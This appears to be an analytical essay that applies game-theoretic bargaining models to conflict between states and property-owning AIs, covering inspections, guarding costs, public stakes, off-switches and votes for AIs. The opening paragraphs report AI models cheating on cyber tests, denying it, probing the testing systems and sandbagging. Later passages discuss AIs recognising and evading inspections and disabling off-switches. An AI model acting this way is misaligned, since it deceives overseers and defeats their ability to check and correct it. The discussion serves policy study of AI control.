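Test scores can be wrong in either direction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated in one set of cybersecurity tests, and that most would not admit it when asked. The AI Security Institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts. In one case, staff had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing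 systems.

Cheating on a task can make an AI look more capable at it than it is, which could contribute to a mistaken seizure. An AI could also underperform on purpose to look harmless. The institute found in 2025 that models could do this when told to, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

Testing AI systems can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most testing about two months later, after tightening controls on internet access and adding real-time monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

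All this evidence concerns AI systems that humans own and can inspect when they like. An AI that owned its computers might have more control over what inspectors saw, unless the law gave them full access.

A clean inspection is weaker evidence of innocence if guilty owners can recognise inspections. Suppose that one AI owner in five is secretly building up its power, and that inspections wrongly accuse 10 percent of innocent owners. If inspections catch 90 percent of guilty owners, an owner that passes has only a 2.7 percent chance of being guilty. If guilty owners learn to recognise inspections and only half are caught, that chance rises to about 12 percent. This is above the 6 percent at which the state in the earlier example would seize the property, so passing an inspection would not protect an innocent owner. If the state kept the surplus, the threshold would be 68 percent, and passing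 would still protect the owner.

Thorough inspection could also make seizure more attractive. A regulator with a copy of the freight AI's weights might be able to run the company without the AI owner's cooperation, so the government would lose less by seizing it. Salib and Goldstein's disclosure duties would therefore work better if an independent body held the weights and the finance ministry could not use them.

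### The cost of permanent guarding

Even if inspections work, someone has to pay for them every year. As in Powell's argument about permanent deterrence, this cost can be a reason to fight even when the balance of power is stable, because the winner could stop paying.

Let m be the share of all benefits that the two sides together spend on guarding against each other, and let a be how much higher the state's chance of winning is if it attacks first than if the AI does. For very patient parties, at least one side prefers to attack when

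m + (1 − d)a > d.

If conflict destroys a fifth of the benefits and guarding uses up 15 percent of them, both sides can live in peace as long as neither gains by striking first. If striking first makes a difference of 10 percentage points, guarding and the first-strike advantage together come to 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23. This is more than the 0.2 that conflict would destroy, so at least one side would rather attack.

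Powell's condition assumes that the winner can stop guarding. A state that seized one AI's property would still have to inspect every other AI owner, so it would save very little. To save most of what guarding uses up, it would have to abolish AI property rights altogether and then police the ban. Suppose guarding uses up 22 percent of the benefits and policing a ban would use up 8 percent. Abolition would save 14 percent, less than the 20 percent that a conflict would destroy, so the state would do better to keep the rights. If policing used up only 1 percent, abolition would save 21 percent and the state might choose it.

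A government could make AIs that own property pay for their own inspections, but Powell's condition depends on the two sides' total spending. This would make the arrangement more attractive to taxpayers and less so to the AIs, while cheaper inspections would benefit both.

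## Securing the human share after AIs become stronger

Limits on AI power may fail or do more harm than good. Even if AI owners will become stronger than the state, the finance ministry might leave the freight company alone today if it could be sure that people would keep a good share of the wealth afterwards. The AI could pay in advance or give the public shares in the company. The state could keep some means of hurting the AI, or the two could rely on political institutions. The value of each arrangement depends on whether it would still hold once the AI could ignore a court order.

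### Payment in advance

Nobody has to trust a promise about money that has already arrived. But in Powell's model the rising party can hand over no more than the whole of the current period's output, which is worth 1. In the worked example, where seizure is worth 12.8 to the state, the first payment would usually have to be much larger:

| AI's later chance of winning | First payment needed if the state keeps the bargaining surplus | First payment needed if the AI takes it |
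|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 3.68 |
| 0.6 | 2.92 | 6.72 |
| 0.8 | 5.96 | 9.76 |
| 1.0 | 9.00 | 12.80 |

If the state keeps the surplus, an AI that hands over a full period's output prevents expropriation only when its later chance of winning is between about 0.41 and 0.47. Below that range the state has no reason to seize the AI's property anyway, and above it the payment is too small. A slower shift in power helps, because the AI can hand over everything it produces for several years before it becomes strong.

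The model leaves out savings. An AI that had saved two years' output could add it to the current year's and pay 3, which covers the 2.92 in the table. It could also try to borrow against its future income, but a lender would worry, as the ministry does, that an AI too strong for the courts could default.

The form of the payment matters too, because the AI may be able to take back a port in ten years but cannot take back a vaccine formula that everyone has copied, or the years of good health the vaccine gave people. The state could also spend the money on its own defences, which would reduce the later shift in power.

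The AI also has reason to be cautious, because the state might take its payment and then seize the company anyway. In Powell's model, the state cannot do this at the old odds of success, because the odds change as soon as the period ends. A real ministry might have months in which to do both. The AI could protect itself by paying in instalments as it grew, but by the time the last ones fell due it would be strong enough to refuse them.

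### Human stakes in AI companies

Instead of one large payment, the public could own part of the freight company and receive a share of its profits every year. In the worked example, if the state received all of the first year's output, it would need about 62 percent of each later year's output to do as well as it would by seizing now.

If the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.6, it can secure 48 percent by force, so it would rather fight than accept the 38 percent that such a stake leaves it. If its chance rises only to 0.4, it can secure 32 percent by force, so it would rather accept the 38 percent.

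In the second case, a stake can do more for the state than a promise to negotiate later. Without a stake, an AI that took the whole bargaining surplus would leave the state with a deal worth only 10.12, less than the value of seizure. With a stake, the state is better protected, because in Powell's simplest bargaining game a party uses force only if it expects more from fighting than from the existing division. An AI that already has 38 percent and could get 32 percent by fighting cannot credibly threaten to fight, so the public can keep its stake even if the AI is the better negotiator.

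This works only if the AI has to fight openly to change the division. An AI that runs a company could change it more quietly, by moving the best freight contracts to a new company that it owns outright, or by reinvesting every year's profit and never paying a dividend. Courts can stop human managers from cheating shareholders in these ways, but the human stake has to survive after courts have lost their power over the AI.

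Other shareholders might help enforce the public's stake. If other AIs held the same kind of shares, an AI that cheated the public would also cheat them, and some of them might be strong enough to object. The company could still single out human shareholders, but that would be harder if people and AIs invested through the same funds, because the company could not easily stop one group's dividends without stopping the other's. In the worked example, with the AI's chance of winning at 0.6, the 62 percent stake would hold if breaking it destroyed about 37 percent of all benefits instead of 20 percent.

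A stake may also discourage investment. If the public takes 62 percent of revenue while the AI pays all the costs, the AI will turn down many projects that would be worthwhile overall. A share of profits avoids this because the AI can deduct its costs first, but it gives the AI a reason to exaggerate those costs.

The state would have to set the human stake when it first allowed the AI to own a company. Taking 62 percent of an established company without paying for it would be expropriation, and other AI owners would see that their property could be taken too.

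In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. A public stake like this is a claim against a firm whose managers and other shareholders are people, and courts can enforce it against them. A public stake in an AI developer would spread the gains from AI more widely, but it would not settle how an AI that owned property would later treat people. Neither would Delaware's draft bill, under which the AI would own nothing.

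### A lasting ability to impose costs

A stronger AI might keep its promises if people could still punish it for breaking them. As Fearon noted, a declining party that could commit to fighting later would not need to fight now.

In the worked example, if the AI's chance of winning rises to 0.4 and it makes the later demands, it will offer the state only 9.6, which is what the state could expect from fighting. A state that had bound itself to fight unless it received 13.6 could get that much, because the AI can secure only 6.4 by force. Peace would then be worth 13.92 to the state today instead of 10.12, and the motive for seizure would disappear. If the AI's chance rises to 0.6, however, the same kind of commitment raises the value of peace only from 7.08 to 10.88, still less than the 12.8 the state could expect from seizure today, because the commitment wins the state the bargaining surplus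 without undoing the shift in power.

A government's vow to fight unless it gets 13.6 is also hard to believe. The AI knows that if it offers 12, the government would do better to accept, since fighting is worth 9.6.

One solution is to leave the government no choice. Salib and Goldstein propose an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips. It is a "dead hand", named after a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. They argue that losing these chips might do people only modest harm, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. The harm may grow as people come to depend on what AIs produce.

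Salib and Goldstein also discuss a global off-switch that would shut down every copy of a dangerous AI. Critics think this is infeasible, but Salib and Goldstein point out that even a switch with only some chance of working would make an attack less attractive. In the worked example, where the AI's chance of winning is 0.6, the switch would have to work about 21 percent of the time to remove the motive for seizure if the state kept the surplus, and about 63 percent of the time if the AI took it.

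A halt in chip production is a weaker threat than an off-switch, because the AI would keep the chips it already had. A halt that took away half the AI's benefits would have to last about eleven years to have the same effect as the 21 percent switch. The AI could prepare by stockpiling chips or building factories beyond the system's reach. Unlike an off-switch, a halt also would not improve the state's chances in a conflict, so it would do little for a state that could not bargain for a share of the surplus.

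Both devices are better suited to deterring a takeover than to protecting the human share. A stronger AI might never attack anyone, but instead ask for slightly lower taxes one year and slightly cheaper electricity the next. No government would destroy the chip industry over one percentage point of tax, and building a machine that did so automatically would be reckless. Yet the declining party in Fearon's model fights to avoid worse terms of this kind.

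Accidents could also make a dead hand worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. Suppose the threat of triggering the system halves what the AI could secure by force, which makes peace worth 15.44 to a state that keeps the surplus. Suppose also that an accidental triggering would permanently halve all benefits and leave the state with no deterrent. If the chance of an accident is 1 percent a year, peace is worth about 13.8, which is still more than seizure. At 3 percent a year, peace is worth about 11.8, and the state would do better to seize the property now. The break-even point is a little under 2 percent a year. Nobody has built such a system, so there is no record from which to estimate the actual chance of an accident.

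The AI would have reason to disable any off-switch before a dispute arose. It would also be hard to get the AI to accept one since, as Goldstein notes, the agreement would itself shift power. An effective off-switch would make the AI's property less secure, because the government could threaten to use the switch whenever it wanted more revenue.

### The vote as a commitment

Political institutions might protect a weaker group without any threat of destruction. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution, even though they knew these men would use it to raise taxes. They argue that the poor would not have believed a promise of redistribution from rulers who kept all the power.

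In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that is able to revolt only in some years. A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. When the threat arises, the elite can redistribute income for as long as the threat lasts, or extend the vote, which lets the poor set taxes permanently.

Suppose the poor are 80 percent of the population but together earn only 20 of a national income of 100. Taxes cannot exceed 40 percent, because above that rate people would move their assets into production that the state cannot tax. The government divides the revenue equally among everyone, so at the maximum tax rate the poor end up with 44 a year. After a revolution they would have 35, because the revolution would destroy so much of the economy.

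The poor would therefore prefer democracy to revolution. But if the elite keeps power, it will redistribute only in years when the poor can revolt. If they can revolt in one year out of five on average, and the discount factor is 0.95, the elite's best offer is worth about 26 a year to them. They would rather revolt, so the elite has to extend the vote. If they can revolt in four years out of five, the offer is worth about 39 a year and they accept it without the vote. In this example, the elite has to extend the vote when the poor can revolt in fewer than about 61 percent of years.

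In the model, a frequent threat makes democracy less likely because it makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state without giving workers real political power, while Britain extended the vote. They later revised their formal result on the frequency of the threat in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) responds to the revised version. The exact frequency at which the outcome changes therefore deserves less weight than the reason a temporary threat produces only temporary concessions.

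British history gives the theory some support. Riots preceded the reform of 1832, and Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s, when there was less unrest, the House of Commons was largely hostile to further reform. It passed the next extension in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927.

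Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class probably also contributed. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) questions whether rulers usually chose democracy and argues that many lost power through their own errors.

Like the poor in this model, the finance ministry can act against the AI now but may never get another chance. In the numerical example, if the poor could revolt only this year, the elite's best offer would be worth about 21 a year to them, barely more than the 20 the poor earn without redistribution. An AI that only promised to share its wealth later would be making the same kind of offer.

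People already have the vote and AIs do not, but human control of taxes and laws might not survive once AIs were stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson's model cannot be used to predict this, because they assume that nobody can take the vote away again. They defend the assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes harder once political parties have formed.

Historical cases show that the right to vote can fail to secure people's share. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. In Germany after 1870, all men over 25 could vote, but landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. Similarly, if AIs ran the ministries and controlled the electricity supply, people might still vote but find that elections changed very little.

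The vote would protect the human share better if people also kept some power that AIs could not easily remove, such as control of essential infrastructure. In the model's terms, the threat would then recur often enough to make promises believable. But a state that could be sure of keeping such power would have had little reason to fear AIs.

### Political rights for AIs

Governments could also give AIs the vote to assure them that people will not take their property. Goldstein supports including AIs in democratic institutions, either as citizens of existing countries or in a new democratic state of their own. The argument relies on the democratic peace, the finding that democracies almost never fight one another, which some scholars extend to civil wars. Goldstein also hopes that AIs with rights inside a human state would identify with that state and have less interest in forming an AI government.

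The democratic peace is a pattern among human societies, and researchers disagree about what causes it. If it depends on voters who fear dying in a war or paying for one, it may not extend to AIs. It is also unclear how many votes an AI should have if it can make a million copies of itself.

Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs in their joint article. On one view they discuss, politics is mainly a struggle over public spending, so letting AIs vote would give them a larger share at others' expense and do little for peace. On another, the vote protects property from heavy taxation, but they note that foreign companies and non-citizens often have secure property without it.

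Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that a small share of the vote would not reassure AIs much. In the model, giving the vote to a group that remains a minority is not a credible commitment, because the old majority still sets the taxes. If AIs had 5 percent of the votes, the other 95 percent could still confiscate the freight company. AIs could protect the company with 51 percent, but they could then also decide how much of everyone else's property to take.

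The British elite faced a similar danger, but in the model it loses only part of its wealth because it can move assets out of reach if taxes rise too far. In the example, the rich keep 56 of their original 80. People who lived off land and company shares might not be able to move their assets out of reach of a government elected by AIs.

A constitution could give AIs a veto over confiscation without giving them control. If taking property without compensation required two thirds of the votes in the legislature, and ordinary laws required a simple majority, AIs with just over a third of the seats could block a confiscation but could not pass a law by themselves. This would make the state's promise not to confiscate property more credible, but not the AIs' own promise. A government that still feared AI owners would have a reason to act before the veto took effect.

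Even limited political rights could therefore lead the state to seize AI property sooner. In the worked example, if the AI's chance of winning will rise to 0.4, peace can be worth up to 13.92 to the state, and it has no need to seize. If votes, allies in parliament and access to official information would raise that chance to 0.6, peace is worth at most 10.88, and the state does better by seizing the property before granting the rights.

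Political inclusion has the opposite effect on an AI that fears losing its property. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, the AI preferred to attack if it put the chance of seizure above about 57 percent. Political rights that lowered its estimate from 70 percent to 40 percent would remove its reason to attack, provided they didn't also improve its chance of winning.

Smaller steps might reassure AIs without changing the balance of power much. A legislature could let AIs that own property testify about laws that affect them, and require a public hearing and a court's approval before any confiscation. These rights would give an AI some warning and a chance to disprove suspicions about it, while leaving the final decision to people.
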